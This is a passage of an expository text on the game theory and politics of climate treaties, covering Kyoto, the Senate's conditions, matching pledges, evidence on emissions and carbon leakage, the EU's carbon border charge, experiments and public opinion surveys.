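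In this game, each country waits out of caution, and either can end the waiting by cutting first in a way that it can't easily reverse, because the other's best reply is then to follow. The penalty has to exceed 2 for this to work, since a smaller one would leave free riding more attractive than cutting. To explore how trade policy might have such an effect, Deojain and Lindequist (2024), in *Greener Thy Neighbor*, combine a standard emissions game with a trade contest in which one country gains what the other loses. They find that the combined game can have more than one stable outcome, and argue that protectionist climate laws, such as the US Inflation Reduction Act, may therefore help countries to coordinate.

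Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Here, each country gains 4 if one of them cuts emissions and 5 if both do, but a country that cuts gives up 3 of its gain.

| | B cuts | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A refuses** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first country's cut. A country that is certain its rival will refuse should cut alone, for a payoff of 1 instead of the 0 it gets if both refuse. If it expects the rival to cut, it should refuse and get 4. Each country therefore gains if its rival believes it cannot cut, and each waits for the other to give in. Country A will keep refusing as long as it thinks country B is more than one-third likely to cut. If both countries are that hopeful, both refuse and get 0.

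Some governments hold the "neither" position from Berlin and want no limits on anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising the cost of a cut from 5 to 7 produces this position. Even if both countries cut, each gains 6 and pays 7, so a government with these costs will refuse every version of the deal.

| Situation | If the rival has certainly cut | If the rival will certainly refuse | If offered an enforceable deal binding both |
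|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Refuses | Refuses | Signs |
| Assurance | Cuts | Refuses | Signs |
| Chicken | Refuses | Cuts | Signs, unless it expects the rival to give way |
| Costs too high for any deal | Refuses | Refuses | Rejects it |

The game of chicken is the worst fit for the United States and China. Keohane and Victor (2016), in *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy*, put China's share of net world emissions at 23 per cent and America's at 12, and conclude that no single country or small group can readily solve the problem. If so, neither country could achieve most of the benefit by cutting its emissions alone. But the tactics of chicken are useful in any negotiation over dividing a burden, because each side wants the other to carry more of it.

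### Tied hands

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asks which driver backs up when two trucks loaded with dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. Strength may not decide the outcome, because, in his words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

His main example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows the buyer would go higher, so refusing to pay more won't convince him. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will lose $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. The buyer then gets the house for $16,000 if the seller prefers that to not selling.

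Schelling thought that a legislature could strengthen a president's bargaining position by limiting what he can concede. Other governments will expect him to concede if he is free to settle on any terms, but not if they can see that he is bound by a law Congress can't change in time. The tactic fails if the other side doesn't notice the commitment or doesn't believe it, or if both sides use it. For example, two people bargaining by post may each sign a final offer before the other's letter arrives, and then there is no sale.

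The Kyoto talks were worse because one side's terms were already set when the other committed to its own. The Berlin Mandate had exempted developing countries from new commitments two years before the Senate opposed any treaty that limited US emissions without also limiting theirs. A party that commits first can force the other to adjust, but one that commits second, to incompatible terms, usually gets a deadlock. Developing countries still had some room to move, since the parties could have rewritten the mandate by consensus.

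### Did the Senate strengthen American negotiators?

Putnam (1988) describes international bargaining as a game that a leader plays at two tables, with foreign governments at one and domestic legislators, lobbies and officials at the other. The leader's "win-set" is the range of international agreements that the domestic side would ratify. Two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

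A small win-set can be an advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States and China disagree only about how many years China's limit should start after America's. China would accept any delay of at least 10 years, and the Senate any delay of up to 20, so they could settle anywhere between 10 and 20. If the Senate reduces its maximum to 12, any deal must fall between 10 and 12, which is better for the United States. If the Senate reduces it to 5, no deal is possible. In 1997 the Senate's maximum was zero, while developing countries turned down even New Zealand's proposal that their limits start in a later period.

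Robert Byrd later said he meant his resolution to help American negotiators, who could point to Congress "looking over their shoulders" to get better terms. American diplomats had done this before. Putnam recounts that during the Panama Canal talks, the secretary of state told the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to find the treaty acceptable.

It doesn't seem to have worked at Kyoto. Hovi, Sprinz and Bang (2010), in *Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto Protocol*, start from the puzzle that negotiators should not waste time on a treaty that one of the main countries can't ratify. They asked 26 German, Norwegian and American participants and observers about three possible explanations:

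- Foreign delegations thought that the Senate was bluffing.
- The Europeans preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weak one with it.
- The Clinton administration had given up on the Senate and wanted a treaty that would make it look good on climate.

Interviewees supported the last explanation most, though some criticised it harshly, and the second by far the least. The interviews are weak evidence because people were judging their own and their rivals' conduct years later. But each explanation, if true, would have made tied hands useless. If other delegations thought the resolution was a bluff, perhaps because it had no legal force and Clinton could sign anyway, it would not have put pressure on them. If the Europeans would proceed without the United States, as Kyoto's entry-into-force rule allowed, threatening to stay out gave the Americans little leverage. And if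 the administration had stopped seeking ratification, it had no reason to use the Senate's terms to get a better deal.

The US administration may also have hoped to repair the treaty afterwards. Hovi and colleagues report that after Kyoto it used meetings with China and other developing countries to promote voluntary targets linked to economic growth, and that American advisers worked closely with Argentina on its formula.

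A statistical study, *The Kyoto Protocol: Two-Level Bargaining and European Integration*, also found that countries' ratification constraints did not affect the bargaining. The United States has signed more than one environmental treaty without ratifying it, and Bang examines climate, biodiversity and chemicals talks to explain why.

The Senate's stance did win a concession in Paris in 2015, when the French hosts changed "shall" to "should" so that Obama could join without a Senate vote. The change weakened rich countries' duties and required almost nothing of China. The Senate had wanted China to accept a limit, which would have been a much greater sacrifice. China had little reason to accept one in return for an American promise that the Senate might then reject. Putnam calls such a failure "involuntary defection", as opposed to breaking a promise out of self-interest, and notes that fear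 of it can be just as fatal to a deal.

He also argues that people who lose little when talks fail will accept fewer agreements, and that most citizens of a large, self-sufficient country such as the United States are in this position. The senators could hold out because few of their voters would notice the lack of a treaty. The senators cared about whether China would accept a limit, and on that question their stance mainly shrank the set of possible deals.

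### Agreements in which nobody goes first

If both governments want a deal but neither wants to be bound alone, they can write the agreement so that it doesn't matter who signs first. The simplest way is to include a minimum-participation clause, which keeps the treaty from binding anyone until enough countries have joined. In the prisoner's dilemma above, neither country could then lose by signing early, because it would get 0 instead of −2 if it signed alone, and 1 if both signed.

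With more countries, a lot depends on the threshold. *Price carbon — I will if you will* (MacKay, Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft, 2015) describes a game in which ten players have $10 each and can pay any part of it into a common pot. A referee doubles the pot and divides it equally among all ten. Players get back only 20 cents for each dollar they pay in, so a selfish player contributes nothing. If all ten paid in everything, each would finish with $20.

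We could add a rule, which is not in the article, that nobody pays until six players have joined, and that members must pay in all their money. Six members put in $60, the referee doubles it to $120, and everyone receives $12. That leaves the members slightly better off than the $10 they would have had with no deal, while the four outsiders finish with $22. If a member leaves, the deal collapses, so all six stay. But a seventh player would finish with $14 instead of $22 by joining, so the other four stay out. A threshold of ten would give everybody $20, but it would also let any player who wanted no deal block it.

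MacKay and his co-authors propose matching instead, a strategy they call "I will if you will". Players still choose what to pledge, but the referee makes everyone pay only the lowest pledge. If that is $4, everyone pays $4, gets back $8 and finishes with $14. A player who pledges the full $10 risks nothing, because if anyone else pledges less, their payment falls too. Completely selfish players will therefore pledge everything.

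Before Copenhagen, the European Union offered to cut emissions by 30 per cent instead of 20 if other countries made comparable efforts. Nobody had the authority to decide which efforts were comparable, so the EU could not be sure what it would get in return, and other countries could not be sure when the larger cut would take effect.

A matching rule also needs something simple for countries to match, and MacKay and his colleagues suggest a carbon price. Each country would use taxes or tradable permits to charge its emitters, on average, at least an agreed amount per tonne. Negotiators would settle one number instead of a separate cap for each country, and the countries willing to join could choose it by a super-majority vote. Each government would keep the revenue and never have to buy permits from a rival. Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft, in *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes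 Cooperation*, add that a uniform price is a natural point for governments to converge on.

MacKay and his co-authors accept that someone would still have to enforce the price, but argue that enforcement is pointless without a common commitment. If drivers each chose their own speed limit, they would choose the speed they already wanted to drive, and the police would have nothing to do. The same applies to a self-chosen pledge under the Paris Agreement. Cramton and Stoft point out in *International Climate Games* (2010) that an international agreement changes the game countries are playing and can make their incentives worse as well as better.

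### Why disputes over fairness get in the way

These devices settle who moves first, but the parties must still agree on what each must contribute. The Kyoto negotiators considered at least ten formulas for dividing the cuts, according to MacKay, and could not agree on any.

A minimum-participation clause can assure China that it will owe nothing until the United States joins, but governments must still decide whether China should then cut its emissions, cap their growth or only reduce its carbon intensity. They must also choose whose participation counts. Kyoto's emissions threshold for entry into force counted only Annex I countries, reflecting the Berlin Mandate's view of who should act.

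Countries that want to match each other's cuts need a unit of measurement, and each unit favours someone. If a rich country emits 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and a poor one emits 5, a 10 per cent cut by both leaves them at 18 and 4.5 tonnes. The rich government can call that equal effort, and the poor one can reply that the rich country's people still emit four times as much. If both instead cut 2 tonnes per person, the poor country has to cut its emissions by 40 per cent. The choice of base year adds to the confusion, as it did with Obama's offer at Copenhagen.

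A common carbon price would also affect countries unequally. At $40 a tonne, the poor country would collect $200 per person, or 4 per cent of income if the average were $5,000. The rich country would collect $800 per person, or little more than 1 per cent of an average income of $60,000. Each country keeps the money and can use it to cut other taxes, so it isn't a straightforward loss, but the poor country has to make a much larger adjustment. A price that starts today also doesn't account for past emissions, on which developing countries had based much of their case.

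MacKay and his colleagues concede that a uniform carbon price alone will not share the burden acceptably. They want rich countries to pay into a fund for poor ones. Payments would rise with the carbon price, giving poor countries a reason to vote for a high one. Governments would then argue about the size of the fund instead. The price would also have been hard to win support for in Washington, where the Senate had already stopped Clinton's energy tax, and transfers abroad would have made that harder.

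It is hard to know how much of the argument about fairness is sincere. The political scientist Robert Keohane wrote in Climate Home News that emphasising equity can make an agreement less effective, because powerful governments may be willing to take useful steps but not to go far enough to treat the weak fairly. He added that equity is sometimes an excuse for governments that dislike an agreement for other reasons.

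### Is free riding the real obstacle?

The games assume that governments watch what other governments do. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2020) argues that other governments' actions matter much less than most researchers suppose. Climate policy hurts some groups inside each country, such as coal companies, and helps others, such as makers of solar panels. In their view, a government's policy depends on which side has more power.

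Aklin and Mildenberger test the usual theory, that fear of free riding drives climate policy, using statistics, archives and interviews with officials and other insiders. If the theory were right, they argue, governments would cut emissions when others did and back off when others failed to. They would also do little until a treaty controlled free riding. Aklin and Mildenberger find no good evidence for either prediction. Governments adopted climate policies regardless of what others did, and whether or not such a treaty was in force. Many cases that researchers had attributed to free riding could equally have resulted from domestic conflict.

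Much of the history since 1995 fits this argument. Europe and Japan ratified Kyoto after Bush rejected it. China turned against coal partly because of smog in its own cities, and in 2025 it promised its first cut in total emissions while the United States was leaving the Paris Agreement. When Japan and Canada refused new Kyoto limits, they did blame the United States and China, but Canada's government had other reasons for not wanting to meet its target.

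Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that standard models of collective action predict neither reciprocity nor inaction, so the tests can't show whether the models are right. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, one country's best choice is to refuse to cut emissions whether or not the other cuts. It therefore has no reason to change course if the other abandons its cuts, so the game predicts a lack of reciprocity.

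The second point is easier to see if countries can choose how much to cut. Suppose a country has two possible cuts, each worth 3 to itself and 3 to its rival. One costs the country 1 and the other costs it 5. It will make the cheap cut without a treaty because it gains 2. It will skip the expensive one because it would lose 2, even though the two countries together would gain 1. A country can therefore free ride, in the sense of doing too little, even while passing many climate laws.

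In *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) were not persuaded that the evidence shows free-riding. Houser, Larsen and Greenstone offer what they believe is the first empirical evidence on whether other countries free ride on American pledges. They compare the reductions pledged by the rest of the world with those pledged by the United States. But the dispute is over whether other countries would have offered the same cuts without an American pledge, and this ratio can't settle that by itself.

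Kennard and Schnakenberg seem right about the logic, but their defence leaves a theory that is hard to test against any country's record, because it fits both action and inaction, with or without reciprocity. The theory also doesn't help much in explaining the Senate's opposition. Domestic conflict explains why senators from coal states led that opposition and why so many of them objected to the cost as well as to China's exemption. If domestic conflict is the main obstacle, a clause guaranteeing China's participation addresses only part of it, since a West Virginia miner could lose his job whether or not China had a limit.

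Foreign limits can still affect domestic politics. A binding Chinese limit would have eased Byrd's fear of losing factories to countries without limits and might have moved some Senate votes, though probably not enough for ratification. Making a pledge conditional may also weaken its influence abroad. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) found, in survey experiments in ten large emitting countries, that only unconditional foreign pledges raised public support for doing more.

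### Telling a sincere condition from an excuse

The best evidence of whether a government's condition is sincere is how it responds when its rival offers an enforceable deal that meets it. A sincere government would sign the deal and try to get it ratified, rather than find another objection. The United States never faced this test because China never made such an offer, and China never faced it because the United States never made the cuts it was supposed to make first.

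Without such an offer, the next best evidence is how a government responds to a clause that gives it no obligations until its rival is bound. A government that is only afraid of going first should welcome the clause. If it refuses, either it dislikes the limit itself or it is holding out for the rival to act alone. A refusal is weaker evidence when the government has never said that the proposed limit would be fair, so developing countries' rejection of New Zealand's plan in 1997 is suggestive but not conclusive.

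The wording of a condition also matters, because a rival can't satisfy a vague one. Byrd asked for binding targets that began at the same time as America's, and an outsider could have checked whether China had accepted any. Clinton asked for "meaningful participation", which was vague enough that he could have kept saying he hadn't got it. To be believed, a government could go further than Byrd and pass its own limit into law, with the limit taking effect on the same day as its rival's.

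## What happened to countries that accepted limits first?

Europe, Japan and several smaller economies kept to Kyoto limits that the United States had rejected and that China never had to accept. Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel had warned that such countries would lose growth and factories to countries without limits. Timothy Wirth had expected developing countries to follow once rich ones led. Economists have since tested Byrd and Hagel's prediction against data on emissions, trade and investment. Wirth's is harder to test because governments usually have several reasons for adopting a climate policy.

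### Compliance and "hot air"

Thirty-six countries took part fully in Kyoto's first round, and all of them complied. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment*, worked this out from the final figures for 2008 to 2012, which became available only at the end of 2015. Nine of the countries emitted more than their limits allowed: Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. They complied by covering the excess, about 1 per cent of capped emissions, with allowances and credits from abroad.

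As a group, the countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their limits allowed. Most of that margin came from the collapse of heavy industry in the Soviet bloc, not from climate policy. Kyoto measured its limits from 1990, just before the collapse, so Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours received allowances for emissions that had already disappeared. *What a Difference Kyoto Made* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) puts Ukraine's 2007 emissions at only 47 per cent of its target. Negotiators call these surplus allowances "hot air", and Shishlov and colleagues estimate them at 2.2 billion tonnes a year.

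They point out that the group would still have complied without the 2.2 billion tonnes a year of hot air. It would also have complied if the United States and Canada had stayed in, which would have reduced the margin by about 1 billion tonnes a year. But both changes together would have turned the group's margin of 2.4 billion tonnes a year into an excess of 0.8 billion, assuming the two countries had emitted as much with limits as they did without them.

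Compliance is therefore poor evidence of effort. To measure effort, researchers have to estimate what the countries would have emitted without the treaty, and they disagree about how to do that.

### Did Kyoto cut emissions?

*Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) covers 40 countries that produced more than 80 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide. It compares their average emissions in 1997–2000, before most governments ratified Kyoto, with those in 2004–07, after they had. Emissions per person grew by about 4 per cent in countries with Kyoto limits and by 20 per cent in the others.

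Kyoto can't account for all of that gap, because a government that expects its emissions to fall anyway has less to fear from a limit and is more likely to accept one. So Aichele and Felbermayr needed something that predicts whether a country took a Kyoto limit but doesn't itself affect emissions. They used membership of the International Criminal Court, along with past population growth. Governments that like binding international treaties tend to join both Kyoto and the court, and joining the court doesn't affect a country's emissions. With this adjustment, they estimated that a Kyoto limit cut a country's emissions to about 7 per cent below what they would otherwise have been.

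Nada Maamoun, an economist, reached the same figure by another method in *The Kyoto Protocol* (2019). Nobody can observe what a country's emissions would have been without Kyoto, so she compared each country with a limit to a weighted average of countries without limits, matched on characteristics such as output, industry and population. She gave the example of Germany in an interview for Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*. If Germany's emissions fall below the matched average after the treaty, the difference is an estimate of the treaty's effect. Across the ratifying countries as a group, she found emissions about 7 per cent lower than without Kyoto. *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?*, a study of 170 countries from 1992 to 2009 by Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso, also finds a measurable reduction.

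Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, think such results are spurious. Emissions were already rising much faster in developing countries than in rich ones before 1997, so a study that assumes the two groups were on the same path will attribute to Kyoto a gap that was already opening. They also built twins, but examined 15 Western countries one at a time, drawing the twins from two separate pools: richer developing countries, and American states, which had never had a Kyoto limit. To test whether a result could be chance, they pretended that 19 places without limits had accepted one. They counted a country's result as significant only if it stood out more than all 19.

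Hardly any of the reductions were statistically significant. Belgium's emissions were significantly lower than its twin's only in 2005, when the gap was 12 per cent. Finland, Norway and Spain emitted more than their American twins for several years. Almer and Winkler's published version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, reports "very little evidence" of an effect.

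Almer and Winkler's test could easily miss a 7 per cent cut in a single country, because even before ratification the twins built from developing countries missed the real countries' emissions by 5 to 19 per cent on a typical measure of error. Maamoun's main reply is that Kyoto was a collective agreement and its effect shows up when researchers look at the countries together. This is a fair statistical point, because errors in individual countries partly cancel out in an average. But Almer and Winkler also averaged their 15 countries and still found no reduction.

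The recession that began in 2008 makes the dispute harder to settle. Aichele and Felbermayr's data end in 2007, so they cover how countries prepared for Kyoto's limits but not what they did under them. In later data, factories in rich countries cut output in 2009 while China's kept growing. If the twins are built from developing countries, some of the recession's effect on emissions can look like the effect of climate policy. American states had the same recession, but they were also replacing coal with cheap shale gas, so using them as twins can make Europe look worse. By 2010 Norway was emitting 77 per cent more than its American twin, a gap too large to be a plausible effect of a treaty.

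The Soviet collapse causes a similar problem for studies that start in 1990, because emissions in Eastern Europe then fell enormously, whatever governments there did about climate change. Almer and Winkler lacked the data to include Eastern Europe in their main results, so those results avoid the problem. Aichele and Felbermayr's data started after most of the collapse, and their estimate rose slightly, to 7.7 per cent, when they also dropped Germany, Poland, Romania and Slovakia.

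Kyoto probably cut its members' own emissions by at most about 7 per cent, and possibly by much less.

### Did the factories leave?

Aichele and Felbermayr tested Byrd's fear of leakage by calculating each country's carbon footprint, which is its own emissions plus those from making its imports, minus those from making its exports. They found that Kyoto had not lowered footprints. The carbon in a country's net imports rose by about 17 percentage points as a share of its own emissions, or by 14 in the journal version, *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (2012).

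Suppose a country emits 100 tonnes at home and its net imports contain another 10, so its consumers' carbon footprint is 110 tonnes. If Kyoto cuts its domestic emissions to 93 tonnes but raises the emissions in its net imports from 10 to 27 per cent of the domestic figure, those imports now contain about 25 tonnes. The footprint rises to 118 tonnes even though the country's official emissions fall. The journal version concludes that Kyoto had at best no effect on world emissions.

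If that is right, it seriously weakens the case for going first. But most countries ratified Kyoto in 2002, just after China joined the World Trade Organization, and Chinese exports then grew very fast. The share of emissions that came from making traded goods was about 9 per cent until 2002 and reached 15 per cent by 2007. Aichele and Felbermayr repeated the analysis without China as one of the 40 countries and still found an increase of 16 points. However, that analysis included the Chinese goods that European countries imported. If Europeans bought more of those goods than people in countries without limits did, for reasons unrelated to carbon, the method could count the difference as leakage.

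Comparing trade between pairs of countries gives a sharper test and an effect of more believable size. Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, used this method and found that a Kyoto limit raised the carbon in a country's imports from countries without one by about 8 per cent. The goods also became about 3 per cent more carbon-intensive.

Inside Climate News' *Rich Nations’ Greenhouse Gas Cuts Canceled Out by Imported Goods* reported in 2011 that Europe's emissions fell by 6 per cent between 1990 and 2008, but by only 1 per cent once emissions from traded goods are counted. Kyoto did not necessarily cause this difference, because American companies were also moving production to China in those years, without any limit on their emissions. The United States had more than 20 primary aluminium smelters in the 1990s and now has only a handful. Byrd had feared that a climate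 treaty would close them, but cheap foreign metal and expensive electricity closed most of them without one.

Europe's carbon market should provide a better test of leakage. Since 2005, power stations and large factories in the EU have needed an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the number of allowances is capped. In *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, Naegele and Zaklan (2019) examined the value of trade and the carbon in it, and found no evidence that the market had caused leakage. Other economists used the German central bank's confidential records to study investment. They found that the scheme had not caused the vast majority of the international German companies it covers to invest more outside the EU, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade*.

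Other researchers do find leakage. Wang and Kuusi, in *Trade flows, carbon leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*, used a standard model of trade between countries and concluded that some had occurred. Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024), in *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*, matched the African subsidiaries of multinational companies with local emissions data. When a company's European operations faced higher carbon prices, its African subsidiaries emitted more. The company also invested less in Europe, although its worldwide investment did not change. This is the pattern Byrd described, but in companies that already had operations outside Europe.

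The early studies found little effect partly because European industry paid little for its emissions. Governments gave away about 95 per cent of allowances in the market's trial phase, companies could use cheap foreign credits, and an allowance cost less than €10 for much of the 2010s. The price briefly passed €100 in February 2023. The evidence therefore shows that a country can accept limits first without losing its factories if it shields them from most of the cost, but there is much less evidence on what a high carbon price does without that protection.

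The wider economic damage was also smaller than in the forecast Hagel had cited, which predicted a loss of 1 per cent a year from American growth. In 2010 the European Commission estimated that cutting European emissions to 20 per cent below 1990 levels would cost €48 billion a year by 2020, or about a third of 1 per cent of output. After ten years, the growth losses in the forecast Hagel cited would add up to about 30 times that share of output. The Commission was hardly neutral, and the two forecasts concern different economies. Still, the EU's economy grew by about 60 per cent between 1990 and 2019 while its emissions fell by 24 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast Hagel cited.

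### Europe's offer to do more

In March 2007, European leaders committed to a 20 per cent cut in emissions by 2020, whatever anyone else did. They offered 30 per cent if other developed countries accepted comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. They meant the offer to draw better terms from the United States, Japan and China at Copenhagen.

The EU's conditional offer to cut emissions by 30 per cent never took effect. The American offer at Copenhagen was worth 3 or 4 per cent below 1990 levels, which few Europeans considered comparable, and China offered no cap. European governments then disagreed about whether to go beyond 20 per cent anyway. In May 2010 the Commission calculated that the recession had made the 20 per cent cut much cheaper than its 2008 estimate of €70 billion a year. A 30 per cent cut would now cost €81 billion, only €11 billion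 more than leaders had already accepted for 20 per cent. Some ministers in Britain, France and Germany wanted to go further, but Poland, which burned coal for most of its electricity, blocked an attempt in 2011 to signal cuts beyond 20 per cent.

Even a precise condition might not have moved China, because the reduction on offer was small. The extra 10 points came to about 560 million tonnes a year, or roughly 1 per cent of world emissions, and China's emissions were then growing by about that much every year. In exchange, China would have had to give up a large part of its expected growth in coal use.

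The threat behind the offer was also weak. Europe had implied that it would hold back if others did, but its emissions were 24 per cent below 1990 levels by 2019, and the pandemic pushed the reduction past 30 per cent in 2020. Other governments had got most of the larger cut without meeting Europe's condition. European leaders later stopped making the larger cut conditional and set their 2030 targets, first 40 per cent and then 55 per cent, without asking for anything in return.

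### Did others follow?

Europe's acceptance of a binding limit did not lead any large developing country to accept one, so Wirth's prediction failed by the measure that mattered to the Senate. The number of rich countries with binding limits also fell when Canada left Kyoto and Japan and Russia refused a second round.

Europe had more success in spreading its policies. South Korea opened a national carbon market in 2015. China ran trial markets with the help of European advisers, opened a national market in 2021, and extended it to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. China's trading system follows Europe's example, but it has so far limited emissions per unit of output instead of capping the total, so factories can emit more if they produce more.

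Germany probably changed other countries' emissions most by buying solar panels. A law passed in 2000 guaranteed high prices for solar power for 20 years, at great expense to German households. Chinese manufacturers expanded to meet demand in Germany, and later in Spain and Italy, and the price of panels fell by about 90 per cent in the following decade. Governments that had refused limits then installed panels because they were cheap, without needing a treaty clause or reciprocal promise. But this way of leading depends on a technology that gets cheaper as people make more of it, and it doesn't help when a country can only restrain an activity.

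### The carbon border charge

The EU now wants to stop giving allowances away, which would end the protection that had kept factories at home. It is replacing that protection with the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a charge on imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers had to start reporting the emissions from making these goods in October 2023. The charge has applied since January 2026, but importers will not buy the first certificates until February 2027.

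For each tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer pays the price of a European allowance, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. Because European factories still receive some free allowances, importers get a matching deduction, which shrinks each year and disappears in 2034. The table shows the charge for two foreign steel plants, assuming an allowance price of €80, no carbon price abroad and free allowances that start from a benchmark of 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. The price and the benchmark are invented, but the deduction shrinks at the real rate.

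| Emissions per tonne of steel | Charge in 2026 | Charge in 2030 | Charge in 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 tonnes (at the benchmark) | €3 | €58 | €120 |
| 2 tonnes | €43 | €98 | €160 |

If the second plant's government charged it €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the plant would owe Europe €100 in 2034 instead of €160, and that government would collect the other €60. This gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon. The design solves part of Byrd's problem, because a steelmaker can no longer escape Europe's carbon price by moving abroad and selling back to Europeans. It doesn't help a European steelmaker that sells to Brazil, where it competes with companies that pay no carbon charge.

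Game theory suggests that a trade penalty can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game only if it is large enough. The EU's penalty is too small to do this for China, which sells well under 1 per cent of its steel to the EU. An exporter can also send Europe the steel from its cleanest plants and sell the rest elsewhere, without changing how it makes any of it. India has more to lose because it sends a large share of its steel exports to Europe.

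Trading partners have both protested and copied the EU's carbon border charge. India calls it discriminatory and argues that it makes poor countries pay for a problem rich ones caused. Russia opened a case against it at the World Trade Organization in May 2025. Brazil, South Africa, India and China have repeatedly tried to put the charge on the agenda of the climate conferences, and at the 2025 conference in Belém, developing countries won a series of formal dialogues on trade measures. The Trump administration also objected, and in August 2025 the EU promised to work on more flexibility in how it applies the charge.

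Turkey passed a law in 2025 to set up its own carbon market, and Turkish ministers publicly linked it to Europe's border charge. The charge probably sped up the law. Its influence on China's decision to add steel and aluminium to its carbon market is less certain, since Chinese officials had planned to do so for years. Britain plans to introduce a similar charge on imports in January 2027. Brazil adopted a law for a carbon market in December 2024, and India is building one.

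### Laboratory games

In an experiment, researchers can change one rule and see what happens, which they can't do with a treaty. In most of these experiments, students play for real money with a common pot like the one in MacKay's example.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the main idea behind the Paris Agreement in *An experimental investigation into "pledge and review" in climate negotiations* (2016). Players faced a shared loss if their group contributed too little. They proposed a group target, pledged individual amounts, and then decided privately how much to contribute. In some groups, the players also reviewed one another's conduct. Review affected the targets and pledges more than the contributions. Where it raised the average contribution, the increase was fairly small.

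So people who know that others will judge them promise more, but may not pay much more. Governments since Paris have acted slightly differently, mostly promising too little and coming reasonably close to delivering it. Perhaps this is because officials ask their ministries and industries what they will accept before making a pledge, whereas a student can name any number.

*Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (2021), by Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels, reports an experiment comparing three ways of negotiating. Players gained and lost different amounts from contributing, as rich and poor countries do, and could refuse to take part. Some groups negotiated individual commitments, as countries did at Paris. Others negotiated a package that set a different commitment for each player, which resembles Kyoto, and others negotiated one commitment that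 applied equally to everyone. The uniform commitment produced the most cooperation, whether or not the experimenters enforced it, and enforcement increased cooperation most in those groups.

This result supports the argument for "I will if you will", which Ockenfels had helped to make six years earlier, since players with separate commitments can each try to shift the work onto others. It is more relevant to how an agreement should be designed than to whether governments would accept that design. The students did not have to satisfy voters or coal companies, and a rule for the game would not reopen a dispute over who had caused the problem.

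Games played by students can show that a rule creates a bad incentive even when the players are few, well informed and able to understand the stakes. They cannot show how large the effect would be among governments, which have decades to retaliate and far more to lose. If pledge and review fails to raise contributions in these games, that is a reason to doubt it elsewhere, but success in the games is much weaker evidence that it would work among governments.

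### What voters want from other countries

Surveys have tested Obama's claim at Copenhagen that voters in rich countries would not accept cuts without mutuality.

For *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries. They found that few people favoured cutting their country's use of fossil fuels only if other countries did the same. Most supporters of a cut wanted it whatever others did, and many opponents would not change their minds if others acted. But people did support punishing polluting countries with economic sanctions or public criticism, especially when those countries had broken a treaty. Such penalties are closer to the border charge than to the Senate's resolution, because a country can impose them while still cutting its own emissions.

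Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer surveyed people in India and the United States to find arguments that might weaken public support for their country acting alone on climate. They varied the policy's features and the reasons given for or against it, and support proved fairly robust (*How robust is public support for unilateral climate policy?*, 2015). Liam Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer then surveyed people in the United States and China about the Paris Agreement, varying whether other countries kept their promises. They concluded that broken promises were unlikely to undermine public support for the agreement (*Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement*, 2019).

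These findings fit the argument that domestic conflict matters more than free riding, and they agree with Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger's finding that only unconditional foreign pledges raised support at home. But people care about what other countries do when a policy will cost them money. For *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013), Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked 8,500 people in Britain, France, Germany and the United States to choose between hypothetical climate agreements. People preferred agreements that cost their households less and included more countries. In a 2019 study of carbon taxes, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer found that Germans and Americans would accept a higher tax if other industrialised countries had one too.

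The two groups of results may be compatible. People can answer on principle when asked whether they support a treaty or a general policy, but when they have to choose between taxes, they will think about how much they would pay, and then it matters whether foreign competitors are paying too. Obama's claim looks exaggerated for voters' general attitudes and more plausible for an expensive policy.

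People also underestimate how many of their compatriots would pay to fight global warming. For *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024), Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. In the survey, 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month, but respondents guessed on average that 43 per cent of their compatriots would. Those who expected more of their compatriots to contribute were also more willing to contribute themselves.

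If that link is causal, correcting the mistake could increase support for climate policy at no cost. The survey alone can't establish that the link is causal, since generous people may assume that others are generous. The survey also covered beliefs about fellow citizens, not foreign governments, so it doesn't show that Americans underestimate China.

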